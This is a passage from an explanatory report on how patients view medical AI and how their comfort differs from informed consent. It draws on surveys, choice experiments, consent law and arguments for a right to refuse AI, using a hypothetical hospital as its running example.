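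As evidence for uniqueness neglect, *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports that people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when participants chose for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human decision. If people had resisted AI only because they thought it inaccurate, choosing for someone else should have made little difference.

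The data do not support Esmaeilzadeh's further claim that the work showed most people preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the experiments, in which 4 on a seven-point scale meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI. Average scores ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 whenever the AI was more accurate than the human. Participants were less enthusiastic about a superior AI than about an equally superior human, but they still preferred it to the worse human.

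Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agreed in their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, that better performance or a lower price can outweigh resistance, and they denied having claimed that people always reject AI. The original finding therefore concerns a preference between otherwise equal options. It matters less to Eastbrook if its tests show that the scan reader and the radiologist find different numbers of tumours.

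A larger experiment found less support for personalisation as a remedy. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 American adults in early 2021 to imagine they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. They chose between a specialist doctor and a clinic where a machine does all the analysis. After weighting to match the population, 47.1% chose the AI clinic. Telling some participants that the AI would use 36 measurements to produce a plan "just for you" had no clear effect (an odds ratio of 1.11, where 1 means no difference). Promising a 45-minute interview with a counsellor who would listen to them raised the odds of choosing AI by a factor of 1.27.

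The two results suggest that patients may care more about being heard by a person than about an algorithm having more data about them. But every version already mentioned that the clinic would analyse the patient's blood and genetic information, so the extra sentence about tailoring may have added little. In Kühne and colleagues' results, people expected less personal care from AI that made more mistakes or cost more, although neither has much to do with individual attention. So people's answers about personalisation probably partly reflect a general dislike of the system they read about.

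### Feeling that one understands

Patients often call AI a black box, meaning they cannot see how it reaches a result. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that doctors' reasoning is just as hidden, but that patients mistakenly think they understand it. They tested this in five experiments with 2,699 people.

In one study, described in Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants rated how well they understood the way a dermatologist or an algorithm finds skin cancer in scans. They then wrote down how the process works and rated their understanding again. A poster on an earlier version of the research (Cadario, 2020) gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale. The rating for the dermatologist fell from 5.08 to 4.52 after participants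 tried to explain the process. The rating for the algorithm started lower and hardly changed, going from 3.99 to 3.83.

Other participants saw a simple diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm examines a mole. Without the diagram, participants were less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, by 0.57 points in one experiment and 1.08 in another. The diagram reduced these gaps to 0.01 and 0.58. Willingness to use the doctor did not fall, so the change came from greater willingness to use the algorithm.

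The researchers also ran two Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. One stated that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other explained that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. The first advertisement was clicked in 3.29% of viewings and the second in 6.36%. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside a questionnaire, but a click requires little commitment, and the advertising system may not have shown the two versions to the same kinds of people.

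These experiments measured how well people felt they understood. A diagram of an inaccurate algorithm could create the same feeling, so a rise in comfort after an explanation does not prove that patients can better judge the tool.

### The same advice with a different label

The word "AI" alone can change an answer. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,280 people saw identical medical advice attributed to AI, a human physician or a human working with AI. People rated advice with either AI label as less reliable and less empathetic than advice attributed to a physician, and were less willing to follow it.

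Most COMFORT patients wanted AI and physicians to diagnose together, so the poor result for a human working with AI is surprising. However, the COMFORT patients were comparing several arrangements and assuming equal accuracy. A person who sees only a label has to guess what the AI contributed, and may suspect that the doctor did less of the work.

The same team found a similar effect on how people view doctors themselves. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician who was described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or described with no mention of AI. Average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 points with no mention of AI, 3.32 for administrative AI, 3.16 for diagnostic AI and 3.15 for therapeutic AI. The differences between the three uses could be due to chance, so mentioning the scribe might reduce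 patients' willingness to see an Eastbrook doctor almost as much as mentioning the scan reader.

A British experiment had the opposite result. Kühne and colleagues describe a 2023 study of 730 adults in which Nurek and Kostopoulou found that people were more satisfied with doctors who used a diagnostic aid and more likely to recommend them. In their scenario, the researchers explained that the software listed possible diagnoses and suggested a test to rule out a serious disease. Patients may react better to a tool with a clear purpose than to an unexplained mention of AI, although nobody has compared the two descriptions in one experiment.

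Newer evidence suggests that the labelled source of advice matters less than its content. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice from a licensed nurse modestly more credible than advice from AI. Whether the advice seemed intuitive had a larger effect, especially when the risk was high. This should worry hospitals because correct medical advice is sometimes counterintuitive.

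Eastbrook's own question used the phrase "software examining your chest scan". The 55% might have been lower if it had used "AI" instead of "software". The managers should use "AI", because patients will eventually hear the tool called that, and a score that depends on avoiding the word will not last.

### Putting a value on accuracy, waiting and human review

In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters to them. Bracic and colleagues used this method in their survey of 3,000 Americans about imaginary visits for a rash. A clinician's presence raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. AI that performed better than a specialist raised it by 32.5 points compared with AI that performed worse than a general practitioner. Approval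 by the FDA added 11.1 points and certification by the local hospital added 7.8. Eastbrook's own tests may therefore reassure patients less than a national approval, even though only the local tests can show how the AI performs on Eastbrook's scans.

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, used waiting time as the price. They asked 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 to choose between screening programmes that differed in the role of AI, its accuracy and ownership, the women represented in its training data, privacy, and the wait for results. The model gives each programme a score, and a higher score makes people more likely to choose it:

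- replacing one of the two human readers with AI: −0.300
- using AI alone: −1.153
- each extra day of waiting: −0.030
- each additional 1% of radiologists whom the AI outperforms: +0.022.

Dividing 0.300 by 0.030 gives 10, so people would on average accept AI in place of one reader if their results came ten days sooner. By the same method, they would wait about 3.7 days longer (5 × 0.022 ÷ 0.030) for an AI that outperforms another 5% of radiologists. Pearce and colleagues put this at an extra week, which does not follow from their own figures.

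The scores also predict choices. Suppose programme A has two specialists who can both see the AI's results and a wait of 14 days, while programme B has one specialist and one AI and a wait of seven days. With everything else equal, B's score minus A's is −0.300 + 7 × 0.030 = −0.09. The model converts this difference, *d*, into the share of people who would choose B:

$$P(B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.09}}\approx 0.48$$

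If B took only two days, the difference would be +0.06 and about 51% would choose it. If B were no faster than A, only about 43% would choose it.

By this calculation, the wait would have to be 39 days shorter to make up for using AI alone, which is impossible when the current wait is 14 days. Adding better accuracy would not make up the difference either. The best AI in the experiment outperformed all radiologists, a gain of 0.55, and cutting the wait from 14 days to two adds 0.36. The total of 0.91 is less than the 1.153 that people deducted for having no human reader.

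These averages combine groups with very different preferences. Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the sample cared mostly about accuracy. For this group, the penalty for AI alone was equivalent to about two days of waiting and could have been zero. For another 42%, it was equivalent to more than 100 days, so no single waiting time would satisfy both groups. The remaining 18% appeared to prefer less accurate AI, which is so implausible that their results are best ignored.

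Other studies estimate how much people would pay for human review. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 choice experiments. In an Australian study of radiation therapy, people would pay $79 for AI that assists staff instead of working autonomously. In a Chinese study of tuberculosis care, patients would pay about $3.25 to have a physician as well as AI. These amounts can't be meaningfully compared because they come from different services and health systems.

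Across the review, effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 applications. One exception was a Danish experiment in which people cared most that physicians were ultimately responsible. Zhang and colleagues warn that a feature's ranking depends on the range over which it varies, as it did in the German experiment. This helps explain why Longoni and colleagues found that the choice between human and AI mattered slightly more than accuracy. Accuracy in their experiment varied only from 81% to 87%, while Bracic and colleagues' participants chose between AI worse than a general practitioner and AI better than a specialist.

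### Correcting a misunderstanding or steering towards yes

Researchers who describe a tool inevitably influence opinions of it. Only 21% of Pearce and colleagues' participants knew that two radiologists already read every mammogram in Australia. The rest learned this from the survey, so the results reflect the opinions of women who know more than most women who attend screening. This influence is defensible because the information is true and relevant to the choice.

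Robertson and colleagues tested two ways of getting more people to choose AI. When the doctor explained that studies had shown the AI to be more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by 48%. When the doctor mentioned having recommended the AI clinic to all patients for some time, and said the nurse had already confirmed appointments there, the odds rose by 25%. If 45% would otherwise have chosen AI, the accuracy statement would raise the share to about 55% and the recommendation to about 51%.

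The accuracy statement corrects a misunderstanding if the tool really is better and patients underestimate it. The same statement would be false advertising for a tool without evidence that it is better. A doctor's recommendation can also be informative if the doctor has good grounds for it. A confirmed appointment makes refusal less convenient but gives the patient no information about the quality of the diagnosis.

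Advice on promoting AI sometimes blurs this distinction. In an announcement by NYU Stern, the business school where he works, Andrea Bonezzi recommends "enhancing the perceived personalization" of AI care. Explaining how the software takes individual differences into account would correct a false belief, but improving the perception when the software doesn't do this would only mislead patients.

Before adding a sentence to their survey, Eastbrook's managers could ask whether they would keep it if it lowered the score. "A radiologist also reads every scan" passes this test because patients need to know it either way, but "We have chosen this trusted system for all our patients" fails. Under the same test, the managers would include facts they might prefer to omit, such as how many tumours the reader missed. Fuller information can reduce agreement as well as increase it, which matters when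 a doctor asks permission to use an ambient scribe.

The managers could then try out the wording on randomly chosen patients and measure what they learn as well as how they feel. Suppose 200 patients read each version, with these results:

| Version | Know who reads the scan | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 60% | 55% |
| Adds "A radiologist also reads every scan" | 85% | 66% |
| Adds "We have chosen this trusted system for all our patients" | 61% | 66% |

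Each addition raised comfort by 11 points, slightly more than chance would be likely to produce with groups of this size. Many patients also learned something true from the sentence about the radiologist, so Eastbrook should use it. It should drop the sentence about the trusted system, which raised comfort without changing what patients knew. Knowledge questions will not reveal every kind of steering, because patients would also answer them better after reading a text made up entirely of favourable facts. Someone who opposes the purchase should therefore read the draft and suggest what is missing.

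### From an imagined tool to a real one

None of the 28 choice experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed compared people's stated preferences with what they actually did. Participants in these studies also receive information that patients rarely get. Bracic and colleagues told people how the AI performed and who had approved it, which they acknowledge hospitals seldom do. Their results show how patients might choose if they had that information.

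Real illness could change these reactions in either direction. Robertson and colleagues suspect that patients would be even more open to their own doctor's influence than people who read about an invented doctor. But someone waiting for a cancer diagnosis may be far more worried about an AI's mistakes than someone answering an online survey for a small fee.

The few studies of patients who have experienced a real AI tool are small. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of AI eye screening, includes one study in which 50 of 75 patients were very satisfied. In another, 12 of 55 still preferred manual screening, six of them because of trust. Patients in both studies liked getting their results immediately. These findings look more favourable than those from experiments with imagined AI, but they exclude people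 who refused the screening, and patients who are satisfied with a quick result do not necessarily approve of the software. Patients were also not asked for their views before the screening, so the figures cannot show whether they changed their minds or would come back.

The effect of a label or an explanation might fade once patients have their own experience to rely on. This could happen within a few visits for the scribe, but it may never happen for the scan reader, because patients do not experience it directly. Eastbrook could test this by randomly assigning patients a short or a fuller description before the scan, then asking both groups about their comfort before the scan and again a month after the result. If a difference between the groups had disappeared by the second survey, the wording would have had only a temporary effect. The managers would need to analyse patients with good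 and bad news separately, since a cancer diagnosis could change how someone feels about every part of the hospital.

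## Why comfort is not consent

Eastbrook could make more patients comfortable with the scan reader by telling them, truthfully, that a radiologist also reads every scan. But even if all 200 respondents said they were comfortable, they would only have described a feeling, not given permission for the software to examine their scans. Their answers also can't count as consent for patients who never saw the questionnaire, since consent has to come from each patient.

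### What consent requires

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) lists the core elements of consent as disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation. A patient can rate their comfort even when all four are missing.

Consent requires disclosure, which means telling the patient what they need to know to decide. In the COMFORT survey, nearly all the patients who had never heard of AI still gave an opinion on its use in medicine, but they could not have consented to that use without being told more.

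Consent requires the patient to understand what they are agreeing to. When Yam and colleagues surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, 16% reported that a healthcare provider had used AI in their care. Only 22% of that group, or about 3.5% of all adults surveyed, thought they understood very or extremely well how AI had been used. A doctor can check comprehension by asking the patient to explain in their own words who will read the scan. A high comfort score doesn't show that a patient understands, because reassurance can make patients more comfortable without informing them.

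A choice is voluntary if the patient could have said no without pressure or penalty. In this respect, a questionnaire may be more trustworthy than a conversation about consent, because patients can tick "uncomfortable" on an anonymous form without penalty, whereas refusing a scribe can mean disappointing the doctor who is about to treat them. One physician asked Lawrence and colleagues, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A patient in the same study suggested that front-desk staff should ask for consent instead.

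Authorisation is an act that permits someone to do a particular thing, and it does not extend to other things. Comfort also depends on the task. In the study, 63.1% of patients were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, 42.7% with AI helping to reason about treatment and 30.1% with AI helping to reason about a diagnosis. If the supplier of Eastbrook's scribe adds suggested diagnoses in an update, patients who agreed to note-taking will not have agreed to the new feature.

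### Comfortable or not, consenting or not

Comfort and consent can occur in any combination, as four of Eastbrook's patients might show.

| | Consents | Does not consent |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | A man having his blood pressure checked likes that the doctor looks at him instead of a screen, and says yes to the scribe. | A woman likes the scribe too, but declines it today because she wants to talk about her brother's drug use. |
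| Uncomfortable | Ruth dislikes the idea of software reporting her next scan alone, but agrees because she will get the result a week sooner. | A man starting treatment for depression worries about who could hear the recording, and asks the doctor to type. |

If Eastbrook treated comfort as permission, it would record the woman against her wishes and deny Ruth the faster result she wanted. Discomfort does not invalidate Ruth's consent. Patients consent to surgery that frightens them, and doctors rightly accept their consent. Ruth's consent would be doubtful if Eastbrook had offered her no other way to get a scan, or if nobody had told her that a radiologist might never look at it.

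The right-hand column must also include patients whom nobody asked for consent, as happened with Ruth's first scan. If these patients don't object or complain, hospitals could easily assume they consented.

### Two consent texts in New York

Lawrence and colleagues studied consent to ambient scribes at NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York City. Between March and December 2024 they contacted 34 clinicians who had tried a scribe, and 18 agreed to let researchers watch them at work and interview them. The team recruited patients separately, using Dscout, a commercial research app, to find 103 NYU Langone patients who reported having had a visit with a scribe. Each completed an hour-long survey for $30.

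Of the 103 patients surveyed, 77 (74.8%) were comfortable or very comfortable with their physician using a scribe. After reading a brief sample consent text with basic information about the technology, 84 (81.6%) agreed. After reading an expanded version that disclosed details of the AI's features, data storage and corporate involvement, 57 (55.3%) agreed.

These were answers to sample wording in an app, although the paper describes the patients as having "consented". In real visits, clinicians asked for verbal consent before switching on the scribe, and the paper does not report how many patients refused. Censinet's *The Informed Consent Frontier*, a software company's blog post, misses this distinction and describes consent rates as having dropped when NYU Langone disclosed how it stored data. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) wrongly reports the 81.6%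 as a rise in comfort from about 75%.

The study's figures show the difference between comfort and agreement. 84 patients agreed to the brief text but only 77 were comfortable, so at least seven agreed without being comfortable. Only 57 agreed to the expanded text, so at least 20 comfortable patients did not agree to it. Going by these figures, both of the mixed cases in Eastbrook's table occurred among these 103 people.

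Some patients who agreed to the brief text objected to something it left out. In the same survey, 61 patients (59.2%) did not want their data shared with the company that supplies the scribe. At least 42 of them agreed to the scribe anyway, since only 19 patients did not agree to the brief text. A doctor who heard those 42 say yes would not have known that they opposed the sharing.

The drop of 26 percentage points is less certain as a forecast. The expanded text added details about storage, companies and AI features all at once, so it is unclear which of them put people off. If patients read the brief version first, the longer one may also have seemed to reveal something that had been withheld. Participants were 37 on average, about four in five had at least a college degree, and people who had always refused a scribe could not take part. Patients in a clinic might react less strongly because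 they can ask the doctor questions, or agree more often because the doctor is waiting.

The study also found that a scribe could make patients less candid, an effect that a consent rate does not measure. About 63% of patients would behave no differently with a scribe running during a routine physical examination, but 35.0% were likely to censor what they said about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. Most patients (77.7%) wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

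A patient can therefore give valid consent to the scribe and then receive worse care, because the doctor never hears about the drug that interacts with a prescription. Eastbrook's doctors could catch this problem with a question about comfort, such as "Is there anything you'd rather discuss with the recording off?", which is easier to answer honestly than a request for permission. Lawrence and colleagues suggest considering a partial opt-in, in which patients accept the scribe for routine visits but decline it for others, such as mental health assessments.

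Some clinicians decided for their patients instead. They said they used the scribe selectively, relying on a "gut feeling" about who would not like it. This spares some patients an awkward question, but it also means that clinicians tend to ask the patients they expect to agree. A high consent rate among those asked would then overstate how many of their patients overall would agree.

### Notice, opt-out and permission

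If a hospital needs consent, it cannot go ahead when a patient says nothing, but under notice or an opt-out it can. Suppose Eastbrook writes to 100 patients about the scribe, and 55 agree, 10 refuse and 35 do not answer. If the hospital needs consent, it can record 55 visits. Under an opt-out it can record 90, although the patients' opinions are the same. The 35 who did not answer may be content, or may never have opened the letter.

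Most Americans want at least to be told when a provider uses AI in their care. In the Pew survey by Yam and colleagues, 72% called this extremely or very important. About eight in ten wanted to know if AI analyses their scans, makes a diagnosis or explains laboratory results, 72% if it takes notes, and 56% even if it schedules appointments.

The survey also found that 53% of adults felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. 63% wanted more say, and only 21% were comfortable with the amount they had. However, "more say" could mean signing a form, being able to refuse, or having patients on the committee that buys the software. Many adults were also judging their influence without knowing whether a provider had ever used AI on them (46% were unsure).

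A survey of American adults in November 2025, reported in the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, separated notice from permission:

| Use of AI | Ask permission each time | Notify each time, no permission needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or choice of treatment | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Clinical notes and visit summaries | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Billing, scheduling and other administration | 45% | 39% | 16% |

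The Michigan researchers conclude that an opt-out may not meet patients' expectations. That is fair for diagnosis, where a small majority want to be asked for permission, but for notes and administration a majority would be satisfied with being told, or with less. People were also almost as keen to be asked for permission for billing software as for a scribe that records them. This is odd, and it suggests that some were expressing a general wish for control and had not thought about each task.

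Patients may value an opt-out they don't intend to use. In interviews for the California Health Care Foundation (2025), most participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI, although many said they probably wouldn't do so. A low refusal rate would therefore be a poor reason for a hospital to remove the option.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, found that telling people that AI is being used does not necessarily reassure them. CHAI (2026) surveyed a panel recruited by random sampling and published the results in January. The survey had 1,456 respondents, according to Health Data Management's *While healthcare rushes to implement AI, consumers worry*. About 75% used AI themselves, but only 13% felt very comfortable with it, while 36% were "a little" comfortable and 20% not at all. AI made them trust healthcare less, said 51%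 of respondents, while 12% said it made them trust healthcare more. More than 80% said clear accountability would increase their trust.

CHAI found only a modest relationship between trust, intentional use and comfort, which is another reason not to infer one from another. It also warns that disclosing AI use without explaining oversight and protections may reduce trust. That risk does not justify withholding disclosure, because patients need the information to decide whether to consent, even if it does not make them feel better. A patient who trusts the hospital less after learning how it uses AI may have good reasons.

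Patients do not always prefer the most informative notice. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* compared notices for such messages and found that participants liked the shortest one best. It said the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools" and did not mention AI. The researchers reasonably take this as support for brevity, but a hospital that chose its notices only by how much patients liked them could end up with the vaguest ones.

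### Permission to use AI and permission to reuse data

A patient who agrees to an AI scribe has agreed to let the doctor use a recording to write a note. The supplier may also want to keep the recording or use it to improve the product. The IAC framework treats this as a separate decision, but American patients often don't get to make it. KFF Health News reports that companies and health systems may use data from an appointment to improve their software without telling the patient. Fewer rules apply once they remove identifying details.

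Many patients care more about this reuse than about the AI itself. Respondents to the CHAI survey were more concerned about the sale of health data than about biased algorithms. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some heart patients assumed their agreement to treatment already covered analysis by AI, and others wanted to give permission every time. Participants were less concerned about consent when their own care team used the data than when third parties might receive it. Nearly all the New York patients rated where the audio goes (96.1%) and who can access it (98.1%) as important to their decision.

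Permission to use the scribe is also easier to withdraw than permission to train a model on what the patient says. If Ruth changes her mind halfway through a visit, the doctor can stop the recording, but once a company has trained a model on what she said, removing the influence of her words is far harder. Eastbrook would need to explain this before she agrees, and to let her use the scribe without agreeing to the training.

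After surveying its patients, UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, required suppliers by contract to use servers in the United States and delete recordings within ten days (*UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*, Becker's Hospital Review). It also lets patients opt out of the AI scribe. A deletion date reduces the risk of a leak, but patients would still need to know whether the supplier can learn from the recording before then.

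### When the use of AI needs consent

Doctors consult colleagues, journals and risk calculators, usually without telling patients or asking their permission. The dispute is over whether doctors can use AI in the same way, or whether patients need to know about it before agreeing to treatment.

American states are roughly evenly divided between two standards for what doctors must disclose to obtain informed consent, as Cohen (2020) explains in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Under the physician-based standard, doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. If few doctors mention AI, this standard gives them little reason to start. Under the patient-based standard, doctors must disclose material information, meaning what a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding. Some states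 require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which would exclude most AI that reads scans.

Whether AI is material depends partly on what it is compared to. If it is one more input to the doctor's reasoning, like a half-remembered lecture, Cohen thinks a court would be unlikely to require disclosure. If it takes the doctor's place, a better comparison is *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a 1983 New Jersey case. A patient had asked for a particular surgeon, but two colleagues operated instead without the patient's knowledge. The court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. By this reasoning, Eastbrook's scan reader looks like an input while a radiologist reads every scan, but it looks like a substitute once the software reports normal scans by itself.

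Cohen disputes the view that AI is different because doctors often can't explain how it reaches a result. Doctors also recommend aspirin without telling patients that they don't know how it works. They do need a good reason to believe it works, such as a trial or a regulator's approval. A doctor who relied on a Magic 8-Ball would have no such reason, and a patient would surely want to know that. By this comparison, evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation, although most COMFORT patients chose the explainable AI over a more accurate one.

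Cohen concludes that American doctors are usually not liable for failing to mention AI. The case for liability is stronger if the patient asks and the doctor lies, if the AI is opaque or has an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather than improve care. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, gave a similar assessment five years later in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). She said there was still little case law and that informed consent doctrine did not necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

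Even where a duty exists, discomfort alone would not win a claim. A patient would have to show that the doctor failed to disclose a risk, that the risk came about, and that the patient, or a prudent person in their position, would have decided differently if told. The claim would also fail if an exception applied, such as an emergency. Suppose the radiologist overlooks Ruth's tumour because the software did not mark it. Ruth was uneasy, but she had read the poster about the software and had the scan anyway, so she would struggle to prove that a fuller conversation would have changed her mind.

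Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, are more inclined to see AI as material to patients' decisions. They cite surveys in which 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. But discomfort is only indirect evidence of materiality. If uncomfortable patients would still accept the same treatment from the same doctor, the AI may not matter to their decision. And a comfortable patient might choose differently on learning that the software performs poorly for people like them.

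A better test, as Cohen suggests, would be a vignette experiment that mentions the AI to only some participants and measures whether they accept a recommended treatment. The experiment in which people were less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI comes close. But no experiment can settle the legal question alone, because a "reasonable" patient is partly a moral idea. The results may also change with the law, since patients might soon take little notice of AI if doctors had to mention it at every visit.

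Mello, Char and Xu would have doctors disclose some AI tools but not all. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises the two factors behind the decision: the risk of physical harm and how far the patient can act on the information. The risk depends on how likely an error is to reach the patient and how badly it could hurt them. Patients can act on the information if they can opt out or change their behaviour in a way that serves their interests. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* presents the result as a choice to "ask, tell, or neither".

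At Eastbrook, the two factors support different approaches for different tools. Software that allocates beds poses little risk and leaves patients nothing to decide, so the hospital could describe it on a website. The scribe is unlikely to injure anyone, but patients can refuse it or choose what to say, so there is good reason to ask their permission. An error by the scan reader could kill a patient, although the radiologist may catch it. Eastbrook should at least tell patients about the scan reader, and ask their permission if the hospital can honour a refusal.

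Eastbrook should not treat its own refusal to offer patients a choice as a reason not to inform them. The second factor seems to imply that a hospital owes patients less information when it offers no alternative, because they are less able to act on it. But they can still ask for a second opinion or go to another hospital.

Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes Mello and colleagues as saying they focused on tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was rare. Vara's certification and Utah's prescription programmes have since made the omission of autonomous tools more important. Cohen's reasoning does extend to these tools. He finds the ethical case for disclosure strongest when doctors lack good grounds to believe the AI or are not free to disregard it, and a radiologist who never sees a scan cannot disregard the software's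 result.

Asking for consent also takes time. If a doctor at Eastbrook sees 20 patients a day and spends two minutes explaining the scribe to each, that takes 40 minutes a day, which could cancel out the time the scribe saves. Lawrence and colleagues propose informing patients before the visit and confirming their choice in the room. If the confirmation takes 20 seconds, the doctor spends less than seven minutes a day on it. The researchers also recommend keeping this consent separate from the general forms patients sign for treatment.

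General forms are quick, but they provide weak evidence of consent. In the Bioethics Today editorial *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London call them "front-door consent", because patients can only accept the terms or go without care at that clinic, and rarely read or understand them. They also object to using consent in place of evidence. A signature does not make an inaccurate scan reader safe. They want hospitals to establish safety, effectiveness and fairness before working out which choices belong to the patient.

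*Race in the Machine* argues that when a tool may work less well for some groups, people of colour should be told that medical AI probably reflects the unequal care they have received in the past. Cohen thinks such disclosure may have a role, for example when a mammogram tool was trained on data from too few Black women but still does better than the alternative. Disclosure would be hard to do well, because hospitals often don't know how a tool performs for each group. It would also leave the patient to deal with a fault that the hospital or supplier should correct.

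### What current laws require

Recent American laws on AI in healthcare mostly require notice. California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, applies when a provider uses generative AI to generate patient messages about clinical matters. The message must include a statement that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed it. The law would not apply when Eastbrook's software marks a spot for the radiologist.

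Texas goes further with SB 1188, passed in 2025, which requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. HB 149, passed the same year, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a healthcare service or treatment by the day they first provide it, with more time in an emergency. If Eastbrook were in Texas, it would have to tell Ruth about the scan reader, but neither law would require it to ask for her consent.

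The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations must also tell people when they use certain high-risk systems, including those that triage emergency patients, to make or help make decisions about them. Most AI in medical devices counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, and this duty does not cover it. A hospital might therefore have to tell patients about software that triages them in an emergency but not, under this Act, about software that looks for cancer.

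Thomas Ploug, an ethicist at Aalborg University, and his colleagues want European regulation to include rights for individual patients as well as rules for safe systems. In the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, they propose rights that include giving or withdrawing consent and requesting an explanation.

The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people in Europe a limited right of this kind. They can object to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, with exceptions that include explicit consent. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines what this means for patients, whose traditional rights do not include a specific protection from automated medical decisions. Because the right covers only decisions that are solely automated,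 a scan at Eastbrook that a radiologist also reads would probably fall outside it, while a scan that only the software reads might fall within it.

Scribes raise a further legal issue because they record conversations. Rules on permission to record vary between American states, as KFF Health News notes, and California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. Some health systems have allegedly failed to obtain consent before AI transcribed visits, according to EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI*. A survey showing that most patients are comfortable with scribes would be no defence, because the legal test is whether the person in the room agreed.

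### Refusing AI

Consent means little if the patient cannot refuse. Ploug and Søren Holm, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, argue that patients should be able to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons include the bias and opacity of AI systems and rational concern about AI's effects on society. Holm (2024) calls the alternative "human only" care in a list of proposed patient rights.

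*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the conclusion but bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism rather than on rational concerns, so a patient need not give a good reason. If the right depended on having rational concerns, someone would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational. The paper would limit the right when honouring it would cost too much, deprive other patients of adequate care, or require the doctor to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment.

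At Eastbrook, the extra work created by refusals would depend on how the hospital uses the software. As long as a radiologist reads every scan, staff can honour a refusal by switching the software off for that patient. If the software reports normal scans without a radiologist, each refusal gives a radiologist another scan to read. Suppose the software would report 4,000 scans a year and a radiologist needs ten minutes for each. If 5% of those patients refuse, radiologists have to read 200 scans, which takes about 33 hours. If 60% refuse, they have to read 2,400, which takes 400 hours, and other patients might wait longer for their results.

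Cohen doubts that patients could insist on care without AI if AI became clearly better. Patients have no plausible right to the many older tests that medicine has abandoned. This is a good argument against requiring hospitals to keep offering inferior care indefinitely, but it is weaker while a radiologist is still available and the software has not been shown to be better on Eastbrook's own scans.

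A second opinion could protect patients where a full right to refuse would be too expensive. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients should have a right to one, but that it need not come from a physician. It could come from a second AI system, which would be cheaper than a radiologist and might catch the first system's errors. But that would not help a patient like Ruth, who objects that no person has looked at her scan.

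## Whether attitudes predict use

If patients can refuse AI, the extra work for radiologists depends on how many do. In Eastbrook's survey, 50 of 200 patients were at least slightly uncomfortable with the scan reader. If the managers expected all such patients to refuse, they would plan for refusals from a quarter of the 4,000 people whose scans the software could report by itself, and radiologists would need about 167 extra hours a year. But when Swedish researchers tried AI in breast screening, only 0.2% of women opted out. At that rate, Eastbrook's radiologists would have eight extra scans to read. Counting uncomfortable patients is a poor way to forecast refusals, even though the Swedish figure may be too low for Eastbrook because a radiologist still read every mammogram in that trial.

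### From belief to intention to use

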